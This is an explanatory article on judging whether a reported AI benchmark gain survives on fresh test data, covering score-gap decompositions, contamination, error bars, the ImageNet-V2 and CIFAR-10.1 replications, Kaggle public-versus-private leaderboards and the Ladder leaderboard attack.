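# How to tell whether an AI benchmark gain will hold on fresh data

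## What a reported gain consists of and which parts can vanish

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, used to compare AI models. When developers release a model, they usually report its benchmark scores beside an older model's. If the new model scores 80% and the older one 70% on the same thousand questions, the reported gain is ten points. Most readers take such a gain as evidence of skill, meaning that the new model would also do better on other questions of the same kind, and often it would. But part of the gain can be specific to those thousand questions, and that part disappears when the models are tested on new ones.

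Benchmarks grew out of the machine learning practice of splitting data in two. Developers train a model on the training set and then score it on the test set, which should contain only data the model has not seen. According to *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, statistical theory required the test set to be locked away, but researchers put it on the internet and went on to publish more than 15,000 papers with results on one small image benchmark, CIFAR-10. To judge such a result, an evaluator needs two sets of questions. The original set is the published test on which somebody first reported the gain. A fresh set consists of newly collected questions that are meant to measure the same skill and that the models could not have seen.

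A score also depends on the harness and the grader. The harness is the software, prompts, tools and limits within which a model takes a test, including how long it may reason, whether it may run code and how many tries it gets. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent (a model that works through many steps with tools) means evaluating the harness and the model together. The grader decides whether an answer counts as correct, and may be a set of software tests, a matching rule or another model. Graders make mistakes. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy, which gave the customer a better solution but failed the test as written. A gain can therefore be credited entirely to the newer model only if the harness and grader stayed the same. *Automated Evaluation of Large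 Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks for identical grading in every comparison but lets prompts differ when the aim is to bring out each model's best performance.

A model's training cutoff is the date after which nothing published is in its training data, so the data cannot include a question first written after that date.

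### Three gaps between the old score and the new one

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks and then had to account for the lower scores that models got on the new images. They started from an identity. Let S be the original set and S′ the fresh one. Behind S stands a population D, all the questions that the same collecting procedure could have produced, and behind S′ stands a population D′. Write L for a model's error rate. Then

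$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The middle quantities cancel, so this holds for any model whatever. Because L counts mistakes, a worse result on the fresh set makes the left side negative. It is easier to think in accuracies, A = 1 − L, which flips every sign:

$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'})$$

The left side is now the level drop: how many points one model loses between the original set and the fresh set.

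The first bracket is the **adaptivity gap**, which is how much better a model does on the actual test questions than on the population they came from. A little of it may be luck. The worrying part comes from test reuse, which means repeatedly choosing models or settings by their score on the same test set. This can happen even if no model trains on any test questions. If a team tries two hundred settings and keeps the one with the best score, that setting will have scored best partly because it happened to suit those questions.

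The second bracket is the **distribution gap**. It can come from a difficulty shift, meaning that the fresh questions are harder or easier than the old ones for reasons unrelated to the models. This gap is not due to chance, so collecting more questions by the same procedure would not shrink it.

The third bracket is the **sampling gap**. Recht and colleagues call it the generalization gap and attribute it to random sampling error alone, since nobody could have fitted a model to the new test set S′ in advance. For their new ImageNet set of 10,000 images, it is at most about one percentage point either way at 95% confidence.

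Suppose a model scores 80% on the original set and 70% on the fresh one. If its accuracy were 77% over all of D and 71% over all of D′, three of the ten lost points would come from adaptivity, six from the change in distribution and one from sampling. But an evaluator can observe only the 80% and the 70%, and many other splits fit those two scores equally well. Recht and colleagues concede that one model's scores cannot separate adaptivity from distribution, so they tested a long series of models.

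### Contamination makes a fourth part

The image classifiers in that work learned from a known training set, kept apart from the test images. The test could therefore shape a model mainly through tuning, and Recht and colleagues mention training directly on the test set only as an extreme case. With language models, training on test data is ordinary, because developers use enormous crawls of the web that contain benchmark questions alongside their answers and forum threads discussing both. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, when a model is evaluated, no outsider knows or controls what it was trained on.

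Contamination is the presence of test questions, their answers or close copies of them in a model's training data. It raises A_S above A_D, so the first bracket already includes its effect, along with that of test reuse. It still makes sense to separate the two effects, because there is no reason to expect them to be of similar size. Each round of test reuse gives a developer little more than a score, whereas contamination can give the model the answer itself. An evaluator also finds them in different places, test reuse in the record of how many variants a developer tried and contamination in the training data or the model's own output.

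The equation does not account for practice in the benchmark's style. A model that has practised on ten thousand exercises in that style gets better at everything in D, so its gain will be just as large on a fresh set in the same style. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns about training on a benchmark's format as well as on its contents. Whether such practice counts as skill depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The Max Planck essay compares the model to a weaker student who crammed harder for the exam, and proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them.

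### Falling scores and shrinking leads

Testing models on a fresh set can show whether every model's score fell and whether the difference between their scores shrank. These two changes are easy to confuse.

If we subtract the accuracy equation for an older model from the one for a newer model, the left side becomes the gain on the original set minus the gain on the fresh set. On the right side, any term that is equal for the two models cancels. If harder questions lower both models' accuracy by eight points, the gain doesn't change, and the same is true if contamination raises both models' scores by the same amount. Apart from chance, a gain shrinks only when some term is larger for the newer model.

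A newer model's score may be more inflated than an older one's. Recht and colleagues note that later models have been through more rounds of tuning on the same test, so one would expect more of their score to come from adaptation to it. A newer language model also usually has a later training cutoff, which gives the test more time to spread across the web before training. In image recognition, however, the order of the models barely changed when accuracies fell on new images. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) accordingly finds only weak support for reading ImageNet scores as absolute error rates, and better support for reading them as a ranking. But those models shared a known training set, and the Max Planck essay, which praises the stability of their rankings, expresses doubt that it carries over to models trained on the web.

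A reported gain can carry over to fresh data in favourable conditions. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared public with held-out tasks and found that average scores differed by no more than 2.7 points. The model rankings on the two sets had a Kendall's tau of 0.87, where 1 means they agree on every pair of models and −1 means they disagree on every pair. Ignoring ties, 93 or 94 of every 100 pairs kept their order. The public tasks were probably too new for anyone to have tuned much towards them, so this result is closer to a best case than a typical one.

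Two models can keep the same ranking on fresh data even if most of the gain disappears, as when a lead shrinks from ten points to one. Gain retention is a stricter measure. It is the difference between the two models' scores on the fresh set divided by the difference on the original set.

$$\text{gain retention} = \frac{A_{S'}(\text{newer}) - A_{S'}(\text{older})}{A_S(\text{newer}) - A_S(\text{older})}$$

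A value of 1 means the gain held in full, 0 means it disappeared, and a negative value means the older model came out ahead. Here are two invented cases, in per cent correct:

| | Older model, original → fresh | Newer model, original → fresh | Level drops | Gain, original → fresh | Gain retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain survives | 70 → 60 | 80 → 70 | 10 and 10 | 10 → 10 | 1 |
| Lead disappears | 70 → 68 | 80 → 68 | 2 and 12 | 10 → 0 | 0 |

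In the first case, both models lose ten points, perhaps because the fresh questions are harder, but the newer model keeps its lead, so choosing it for that lead was right. In the second case, scores fall by only seven points on average, but the entire gain was an artefact of the original set. Judging by the fall in scores alone would make the first benchmark look worse, even though its gain held.

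Gain retention has its own weakness because a percentage point is harder to gain at some scores than at others. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, which they don't claim is the true explanation. Each classifier has a skill, each image has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer follows a bell-curve function of the gap between them. If two models score 90% and 95%, making the questions harder by half a unit on the bell curve's scale lowers their scores to about 78% and 87%, which gives a gain retention of 1.8. Making the questions easier by the same amount raises the scores to about 96% and 98%, which gives a retention of 0.4. Retention differs even though the models are the same and neither has seen a test question. Retention figures therefore need careful interpretation when the fresh set differs greatly in difficulty from the original, especially if the scores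 are near 100%.

### When a gain is too small to judge

All of this presupposes that there was a gain to begin with. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger population that nobody sees. The standard error measures how far a score typically strays from the population value through the luck of the draw. For an accuracy p on n independent questions, with each answer simply right or wrong, it is

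$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the usual 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to each side. If two models, A and B, took different questions, their errors add up:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

If they took the same questions, the evaluator can compare them question by question. Models tend to find the same questions hard, and this shared part of the luck cancels. With ρ for the correlation between their question-by-question scores, the paired standard error is

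$$SE_{A-B,\ paired} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A SE_B}$$

Published announcements rarely give ρ. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, supplies a way round this. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the paired standard error of the difference was on most benchmarks about as large as the standard error of one model alone, which corresponds to a ρ of about one half. (Multiple-choice tests on which models score near guessing level are an exception.) For two models that both score around 80%, the formulas and Wang's rule give these figures, in percentage points:

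| Questions | SE of one score | SE of difference, unpaired | SE of difference, paired | Gain needed at 95%, unpaired | Gain needed at 95%, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 11.1 | 7.8 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

At 50% accuracy, every figure is a quarter larger. A three-point gain is little evidence of a real improvement on a 100-question benchmark, and it still falls short on 500 questions. The last two columns also understate the gain needed for reliable detection, because a true gain of exactly the listed size would fall below the threshold half the time. Miller calculates that detecting a true three-point difference in four out of five experiments takes about 969 questions, optimistically assuming that a model's answer to a given question never varies. Wang's rule at 80% accuracy gives a number closer to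 1,400.

When the results for each question are public, you can calculate the gain's significance directly instead of relying on a rule of thumb. Suppose that, out of 500 questions, only the newer model is right on 60 and only the older model is right on 35, a gain of five points. Dividing the difference in wins by the square root of their sum, 25/√95, gives about 2.6 standard errors, well above 1.96. The unpaired formula would give about 2.0, which is borderline.

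Wang separates two sources of this noise. Models give different answers when asked the same question again, and a benchmark contains only one possible draw of questions. Repeating the test and averaging the results removes the first kind. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that averaging cuts the smallest detectable paired difference from 8 points to between 2 and 4. Repetition can't remove the second kind, which remains a problem on fresh data because a fresh set is another draw. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which presents the US standards agency's statistical guidance AI 800-3, similarly distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", on the fixed questions, from "generalized accuracy", on the wider universe of similar ones. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

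The formulas also treat every question as independent, though questions often aren't. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, so the test provides about as much information as a thousand independent questions would. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing (2026) found the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines to be 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true ones 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as stated. Even a correct error bar covers only sampling error, so a test with ten thousand contaminated questions would give a very narrow interval around a score that is too high.

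Noise in both question sets affects gain retention. Suppose a newer model leads by five points on 500 original questions and by two points on 500 fresh ones, a retention of 0.4. Each gain has a paired standard error of about 1.8, so the three-point drop in the lead has a standard error of about 2.5. These results are equally compatible with a gain that held in full and one that vanished. With 10,000 questions in each set, the same drop would be more than five standard errors.

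## Collecting a fresh test set without making it harder

The safest fresh set is one that a benchmark's makers collected along with the original, split off at random and kept hidden. Its examples come from the same population as the published ones, so the distribution gap is zero. Recht and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks keep such a "super hold-out", but they knew of none for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so they had to collect new images years later by repeating the original makers' steps. Wherever they could not repeat a step exactly, the new images could come out harder.

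### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 very small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, truck and airplane. Its makers paid students to pick suitable images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 keywords. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword and found an odd mix. The most common keyword in the airplane class, for example, is "stealth bomber", so a fresh set full of ordinary airliners would have been a different test. They therefore took the 25 most common keywords in each class, which cover more than 95% of the dataset, and drew new images in the same proportions.

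*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) introduced CIFAR-10.1, a new test set for CIFAR-10. One author took the role of the original student labellers and followed their instruction sheet to choose about 9,000 candidate images. A second author, in the role of the researchers who had checked the students' work, threw out anything unclear. They then removed near-duplicates, both among the candidates and of images in the original dataset, and sampled 2,000 images from the rest. They kept the set small because some keywords had few good pictures left, and using up the last of them would have made the test harder. They ran no classifier on the images until the set was finished.

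ImageNet was harder to copy. It has 1,000 classes, and most papers report accuracy on its 50,000 validation images, nearly all from the photo site Flickr. Recht and colleagues also searched Flickr, but they used the year after the benchmark's final release in July 2012 (two years for classes that ran short), because the original makers might already have taken the best pictures from their own period. They sorted the results by upload date rather than relevance, because Flickr's relevance ranking might rely on a model trained on ImageNet, which would favour pictures that such models classify easily.

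The searches returned 208,145 candidate images, many of them useless. To filter them, Recht and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks that the ImageNet team had also used. Each task showed 48 images with the definition of a class, and the worker ticked those containing the object. The instructions were essentially the original ones. At least ten workers saw each image, and an image's **selection frequency** is the share of those workers who ticked it. The grids also included some original validation images, so the same workers rated both old and new images. The old images had an average selection frequency of 71%.

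Nobody could recover the exact cut-off that the ImageNet team had applied years earlier to a different population of workers. Recht and colleagues therefore built three versions from one pool, each with ten images per class:

| Version | Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same spread of selection frequencies as the original images of that class | 73% | −11.8 |
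| Threshold0.7 | Random draw from images that at least 70% of workers ticked | 85% | −3.2 |
| TopImages | The images that most workers ticked | 93% | +2.1 |

All three test sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs, and workers selected these images at least as often as the original ones. Yet accuracy differs by 14 points between the first set and the last, about the same as the spread among nearly all the neural networks Recht and colleagues tested. An evaluator who had built only TopImages would have reported that models do slightly better on fresh data.

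MatchedFrequency was intended as the faithful copy, and "ImageNet-V2" usually refers to this version. The researchers also checked every image in it by eye over 33 rounds, replacing errors such as some "great white sharks" that were museum models. This review raised one network's accuracy by about four points, so it cannot have caused the drop in accuracy.

### The scores fell and the gains held

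Recht and colleagues ran 34 models on CIFAR-10.1 and 67 on ImageNet-V2, and every one scored lower than on the original test set. Scores fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They equate the ImageNet drop to roughly five years of progress. No model moved more than four places in the CIFAR-10 ranking or five in the ImageNet ranking.

When they plotted each model's fresh accuracy against its original accuracy, the points lay close to a straight line. In per cent correct, the lines are

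$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad A_{S'} = 1.69\,A_S - 72.7$$

$$\text{ImageNet:}\quad A_{S'} = 1.11\,A_S - 20.2$$

with 95% intervals for the slope of 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19. The slope can be read as a gain retention. If two models lie on the line and we subtract one from the other, the constant cancels, and the gain on the fresh set equals the slope times the gain on the original. A ten-point gain on ImageNet typically became an 11-point gain on the new images.

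Individual pairs of models show the same thing. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, fell from 56.5% accuracy on the original ImageNet test set to 44.0% on the new one. PNASNet, the best model on the original set, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Its lead over AlexNet therefore grew from 26.4 points to 28.2, a gain retention of 1.07. On CIFAR-10, the early network cudaconvnet fell from 88.5% to 77.5%, while the best model, trained with AutoAugment, fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. The lead grew from 9.9 points to 18.0, a retention of 1.82.

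If years of test reuse had inflated the later models' scores more than the earlier ones', the slopes should have been below 1. Recht and colleagues conclude that adaptation to the test set does not explain the drops, perhaps because researchers try such similar models. They concede that test reuse could have raised every model's score by about the same amount, which would lower the line without changing its slope or affecting the gains between models.

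### Points and log-odds

A retention of 1.82 looks too good, and most of the excess comes from the 100% ceiling on accuracy. Cudaconvnet got 11.5% of the images wrong on the original set, so no model could lead it by more than 11.5 points. It got 22.5% wrong on the fresh set, which raised the largest possible lead to 22.5 points. A flawless classifier would therefore have shown a retention of 1.96 without improving between the two sets.

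Measured by mistakes, however, the AutoAugment model's advantage over the older cudaconvnet shrank on the fresh images. Cudaconvnet made about seven times as many mistakes as the newer model on the original images, and five times as many on the fresh ones.

The log-odds scale takes this into account. It divides the share of right answers by the share of wrong ones and takes the natural logarithm:

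$$\text{logit}(A) = \ln\frac{A}{1-A}$$

In log-odds, an accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6, so the step from 90% to 99% is slightly larger than the step from 50% to 90%. On CIFAR-10, the two models score 2.04 and 4.12 on the original set, a gain of 2.08, and 1.24 and 3.06 on the fresh set, a gain of 1.82 (the match with the earlier 1.82 is a coincidence). Retention in log-odds is therefore about 0.87.

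A third option is the bell-curve scale, usually called probit, which converts an accuracy into the number of standard deviations that would produce it under a normal distribution. It stretches the ends too, though less strongly. For the same two pairs of models, the three scales give these retentions:

| Pair | Points | Bell-curve scale | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to PNASNet, ImageNet | 1.07 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
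| cudaconvnet to AutoAugment, CIFAR-10 | 1.82 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The CIFAR-10 gain nearly doubled, stayed the same or shrank by an eighth, depending on the scale used to measure it. The choice of scale matters much less for ImageNet, where both models are further from perfect accuracy.

A line fitted in percentage points is hard to trust over a wide range of accuracies. The CIFAR-10 line predicts that a model with 43% on the original set would score zero on the fresh one, although random guessing among ten classes gets 10%. Lines on the bell-curve and log-odds scales also fit better. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) measured how much of the variation in fresh accuracy each kind of line explains on the two benchmarks, and found about 98% in points, 99.5 to 99.6% on the bell-curve scale and 99.6 to 99.8% in log-odds. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021)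 found much the same on ImageNet-V2 and on CIFAR-10.2, another replication of CIFAR-10.

Choosing between the two curved scales is harder. Their fits differ by a fraction of a per cent, but the retentions they give for CIFAR-10 differ by 0.13. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) raises the possibility that the good bell-curve fit is luck, because two joined straight lines describe the ImageNet results equally well. With only 2,000 fresh images, the figure of 0.87 also has a standard error of roughly 0.07 if we treat the four scores as independent, so it is hard to distinguish from 1.

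Even a retention that is truly below 1 on a curved scale need not mean that anyone overfitted. In the simple model of skill and difficulty from Recht and colleagues, suppose image difficulty has a standard deviation of σ₁ in the original set and σ₂ in the fresh one. Gain retention on the bell-curve scale is then

$$u = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

for every pair of models. The average difficulty has dropped out, which is why this scale suits sets that differ in difficulty. But the spread has not. If the fresh images vary somewhat more in difficulty, say σ₂ = 1.2 against σ₁ = 1, retention is 0.91 even though nobody has tuned anything to the test.

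An evaluator can calculate retention in percentage points if all four scores lie between about 30% and 70%, because log-odds give nearly the same result there. For scores above 90%, it is safer to calculate it in log-odds as well. If retention is above 1 on one scale and below 1 on the other, the evaluator can't tell from the fresh set whether the gain shrank.

### How noisy votes made the copy harder

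MatchedFrequency had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the original images, but models still lost almost 12 points on it. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of this loss to the matching. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of the share of all workers who would select an image. Recht and colleagues matched images on these estimates, but the true selection frequencies of two images with the same estimate can differ in a predictable direction if the images come from different pools.

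Here is an invented example. Suppose there are only two kinds of picture, clear ones that 90% of workers would tick and murky ones that 60% would tick. The original set has already been through a filter, so 80% of its pictures are clear. In the raw pool from Flickr only 30% are. Now take a picture that exactly eight of ten workers ticked. A clear picture gets that result 19.4% of the time and a murky one 12.1% of the time. Weighting these chances by how common each kind is gives:

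| | Picture from the original set | Picture from the raw pool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is clear, before the vote | 80% | 30% |
| Chance that it is clear, after 8 of 10 ticks | 87% | 41% |
| Share of all workers who would tick it, on average | 86% | 72% |

Both pictures have a recorded selection frequency of 80%, so the replicator would treat them as a match. But the one from the raw pool is more likely to be an unclear picture that got more votes than usual by chance. A test set built from such matches is harder than the original. The replicator can't detect this from the votes used to build the set, because those same votes made the unclear pictures look clearer than they are.

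More votes reduce the bias. Engstrom and colleagues work this out exactly for a simple case in which both pools follow beta distributions, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. With n votes per image, the matched set is a mixture:

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{original}} \;+\; \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{pool}}$$

where α and β set the shape of the raw pool's curve. With α = β = 2 and ten votes, the result is the same as if 29% of the images had come from the pool with no filtering at all. With 40 votes that share falls to 9%, and it never quite reaches zero.

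To see whether this had happened to ImageNet-V2, Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new votes per image, with old and new images mixed in the same grids. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the new images had previously been two points ahead. Both figures are higher than before, probably because Engstrom and colleagues screened the workers more strictly. They also reran the matching on Recht and colleagues' votes, using five votes per image instead of ten. The accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise was causing the drop.

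They then estimated how models would have scored if the new images had matched the old ones. Reweighting the new images by the 40-vote selection frequencies cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Frequencies based on 40 votes are still noisy, so they tried two further corrections. The jackknife, a standard method that estimates bias by leaving out one annotator at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the underlying selection frequencies reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. By that last estimate, about 70% of the 11.7-point drop came from a difficulty shift that the replicators introduced while trying to match the old images.

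Engstrom and colleagues found that the correction also lowers the slope, from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. The corrected slope gives little support to the claim that ImageNet gains grew on fresh images, but it still supports the more useful claim that they held.

The remaining 3.6 points could come from test reuse, from some other difference between the images, or from biases that the correction doesn't cover. Engstrom and colleagues name two such biases, both of which would make the true remainder smaller. First, some workers are more willing than others to tick any image, which adds noise that their model leaves out. Second, the original images were screened twice, by the ImageNet team's workers and by the later ones, while the new images were screened only by the later workers.

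Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, offer a partly rival explanation for the drop in accuracy. Many photographs show several objects, but the standard score accepts only one label. By their count, 48% of ImageNet-V2 images have more than one valid label, compared with 16% of the original images. Across 315 models, accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points under the standard score and by 0 to 11 points when any valid label counted. Under the second method, 78 models lost less than one point.

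This explanation is weakest in its labels, which came from separate annotation projects for the two sets. The ImageNet-V2 project may have accepted more labels per image. Anzaku and colleagues quote an earlier estimate by Shankar and colleagues, who labelled 1,000 images from each set and found more than one valid label on 34.4% of the new images and 30.0% of the old. A difference of four percentage points would explain far less of the drop in accuracy than one of 32. The two explanations may also overlap, since workers may hesitate to tick a cluttered picture, so subtracting both corrections from the same drop could count part of it twice.

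### Checking a fresh set for difficulty shift

The most direct check is to measure difficulty again with votes that weren't used to choose the questions. This would have exposed the problem in ImageNet-V2 early. Engstrom and colleagues split the original votes in half, chose images with one half and checked them with the other. The chosen images had an average selection frequency of 71% in the first half and 69% in the second. The votes used for checking should cover both the old and new test sets, and labellers should see items from both mixed together, without knowing which set each item came from.

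Matching on something that can be measured exactly, such as passage length, is better still. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, rebuilt SQuAD, which tests models with questions about Wikipedia passages. They drew 48 new articles from the same list of 10,000 as the original, used the text from around SQuAD's release in 2016, and gave crowdworkers the same instructions and interface. They also matched passage lengths. More than 100 models scored within 1.5 F1 points of their old results on average, where F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. The slope of new scores against old ones was 0.92, so a ten-point gain on the original test typically became a gain of about nine on the new one. Closely copying the original procedure can evidently avoid most of the difficulty shift, at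 least when questions aren't selected by vote.

A replicator can also have people take both tests. In the SQuAD work, the authors themselves answered about 1,000 questions on each set. On new questions about *New York Times* articles, the models' scores fell by 3.8 points on average and the humans' by 0.1. On Amazon reviews, the drops were 17.4 and 3.0. The human drop suggests the reviews were somewhat harder, but not nearly enough to explain the models' drop.

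A human baseline can miss a shift that matters to models. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* reports that five trained labellers were equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while every model did worse on ImageNet-V2. However, crowd workers were less likely to select ImageNet-V2 images as matching their labels. Both results can be true, because a careful expert can identify an unclear image that a hurried worker passes over. The human baseline also needs a large sample. Nine graduate students labelled the images that models found hardest in CIFAR-10 and its newer test set, CIFAR-10.1. They did 0.8 points better on the new images, but there were only 115 of those, so each student's score could be off by eight points or more.

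Recht and colleagues also tried several checks that need no human judges. In one, they trained networks to tell old CIFAR-10 images from new ones, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, barely better than chance. In another, they added half of the new images to a model's training data, which should help if the new images are of a different kind. The model's accuracy on the other half rose only from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and to 85.4% in another. Neither check found a clear difference between the old and new images, yet models still lost 3 to 15 points on the new ones. Passing such checks is therefore weak evidence that two sets are equally hard, though failing one would be informative.

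The original set deserves the same scrutiny, since it may have been unusually easy. About 800 of the 10,000 original CIFAR-10 test images turned out to be near-duplicates, and models got almost all of them right. For a model at 93%, we can remove their effect by solving

$$0.93 = 0.92\,x + 0.08 \times 1.00$$

which gives x = 92.4%. The duplicates explain 0.6 points of a drop of more than eight. Reshuffling the original training and test images into new splits showed that the published split was not a lucky one either, as accuracy stayed within about a point. The fresh set also had too few ships, 8% of the images instead of 10%, and correcting that changed the weaker models' scores by about 0.3 points and the best model's drop not at all. None of these checks costs much, and each one removes a possible excuse.

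Language benchmarks seldom come with a selection frequency, so a replicator needs another measure of difficulty. *CurveShift* (2026) uses human experts' estimates of how long each task should take. It warns that measuring difficulty by how many current models get a question right is circular when those same models are being compared.

A replicator who has to filter questions by model scores can at least measure the bias this introduces. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, used a pool of models to cut 2,665 questions down to a harder 1,696, then repeated the filtering with one model at a time left out of the pool. The ranking of the left-out models matched their ranking on the full set, but one of them, gemma-4-31B, scored 61.3% on the questions chosen without its scores and 59.0% on the published set, which was chosen with them. That 2.3-point difference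 is small next to a 12-point drop in scores, but it can distort a comparison between two models. If the older model was in the pool and the newer one came out later, only the older model has this extra disadvantage, so the gain looks larger than it is.

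## Counting the attempts behind a reported score

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, keeps a hidden second test set of the kind that the makers of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet never set aside. It randomly divides each competition's test set into a public part and a private part. Contestants submit answers to every question without knowing which part it belongs to. They see their score on the public part immediately and can change their model and try again. The private scores stay hidden until the competition closes, when they decide the winner. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution, so a model that does better on the public part than on the private one has either been lucky or been adapted to the public questions.

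### Thousands of submissions, gaps of about a point

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 that used plain accuracy, plotting every submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. In 33 of the 34, the points lay near the diagonal, so a gain on the public part came with about the same gain on the private part. One of these competitions had 35,247 submissions. If contestants had mainly been fitting their models to the public questions, public accuracy would have kept rising in later submissions while private accuracy stayed flat.

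The submissions with the highest public scores should be the most adapted to the public test data, so Roelofs and colleagues also plotted the top tenth separately. In two of the four largest competitions, these submissions still had about the same public and private accuracy. In a competition to predict purchases for the insurer Allstate, public accuracy was about one point higher than private accuracy, on scores of around 55%. In a speech recognition competition, public accuracy was lower by about the same amount.

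A stricter test did find signs of adaptation. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as each one they observed. Large gaps were more common than expected by chance. The excess was greatest in the top tenth of submissions and smallest among each team's first submissions, as one would expect from test reuse. But with nearly 200,000 test examples, as in the Allstate competition, even a tiny gap is statistically significant, and submissions built with the same software libraries tend to deviate together.

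Only five of the 34 competitions had average gaps well outside the normal range of about two points either way, and each had something wrong with its test set. One had not split its data randomly. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, so it had far fewer independent examples than it seemed to. The other three had tiny test sets, with 90 examples in the public part of one and 209 and 100 in the private parts of the others.

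Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptation. Many language-model benchmarks, including HumanEval, are far smaller, and the Kaggle results are least reassuring for tests of that size. Kaggle contestants also risk losing the prize if they overfit the public test data, because the private score decides the winner. AI developers who announce a benchmark score usually don't have to do well on a second, hidden test.

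Some contestants overfit to a competition's public leaderboard. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team that led the public ranking in a contest about detecting the Higgs boson but finished eighth on the private one. The team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting parameters semi-automatically, and its public scores show a sharp peak that is missing from its private ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) concludes that contestants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. However, many of the competitions it plots were chosen because they had the largest gaps between public and private results.

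A fall in rank is weaker evidence than a fall in score, because chance easily reorders models with nearly equal scores. On MS MARCO, a benchmark for search engines, the leading public system came third or fourth on average when *MS MARCO* (2021) tested it on only 45 private queries, compared with 5,793 public ones.

The longest-running case of test reuse is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used to test classifiers since the 1990s. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) recovered the other 50,000 by working out how the makers had processed the original scans. Although the distributed digits had been reused for 25 years, error rates on the recovered digits differed only slightly, and the classifiers kept broadly the same order, as they did on ImageNet. Yadav and Bottou attribute this to researchers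 having compared classifiers on the same digits, which cancelled much of the chance variation.

### Why the worst case rarely happens

In theory, test reuse could do much more damage. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject at all. Here is a version of it for a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits random answers many times. About half of the submissions score slightly above 50% and the rest slightly below. The attacker reverses every answer in the submissions that scored below 50%, so that all of them are now slightly better than chance on these particular questions. Then the attacker takes a majority vote of all the submissions on each question. With k submissions and n questions, the expected public score is roughly

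$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. After 100 submissions the attacker scores about 60%, and after 1,000 about 79%. On fresh questions the same method still gets 50%. Simply keeping the best of 1,000 random submissions would have given only about 55%, because that uses the feedback once, while the vote uses a little information from every submission.

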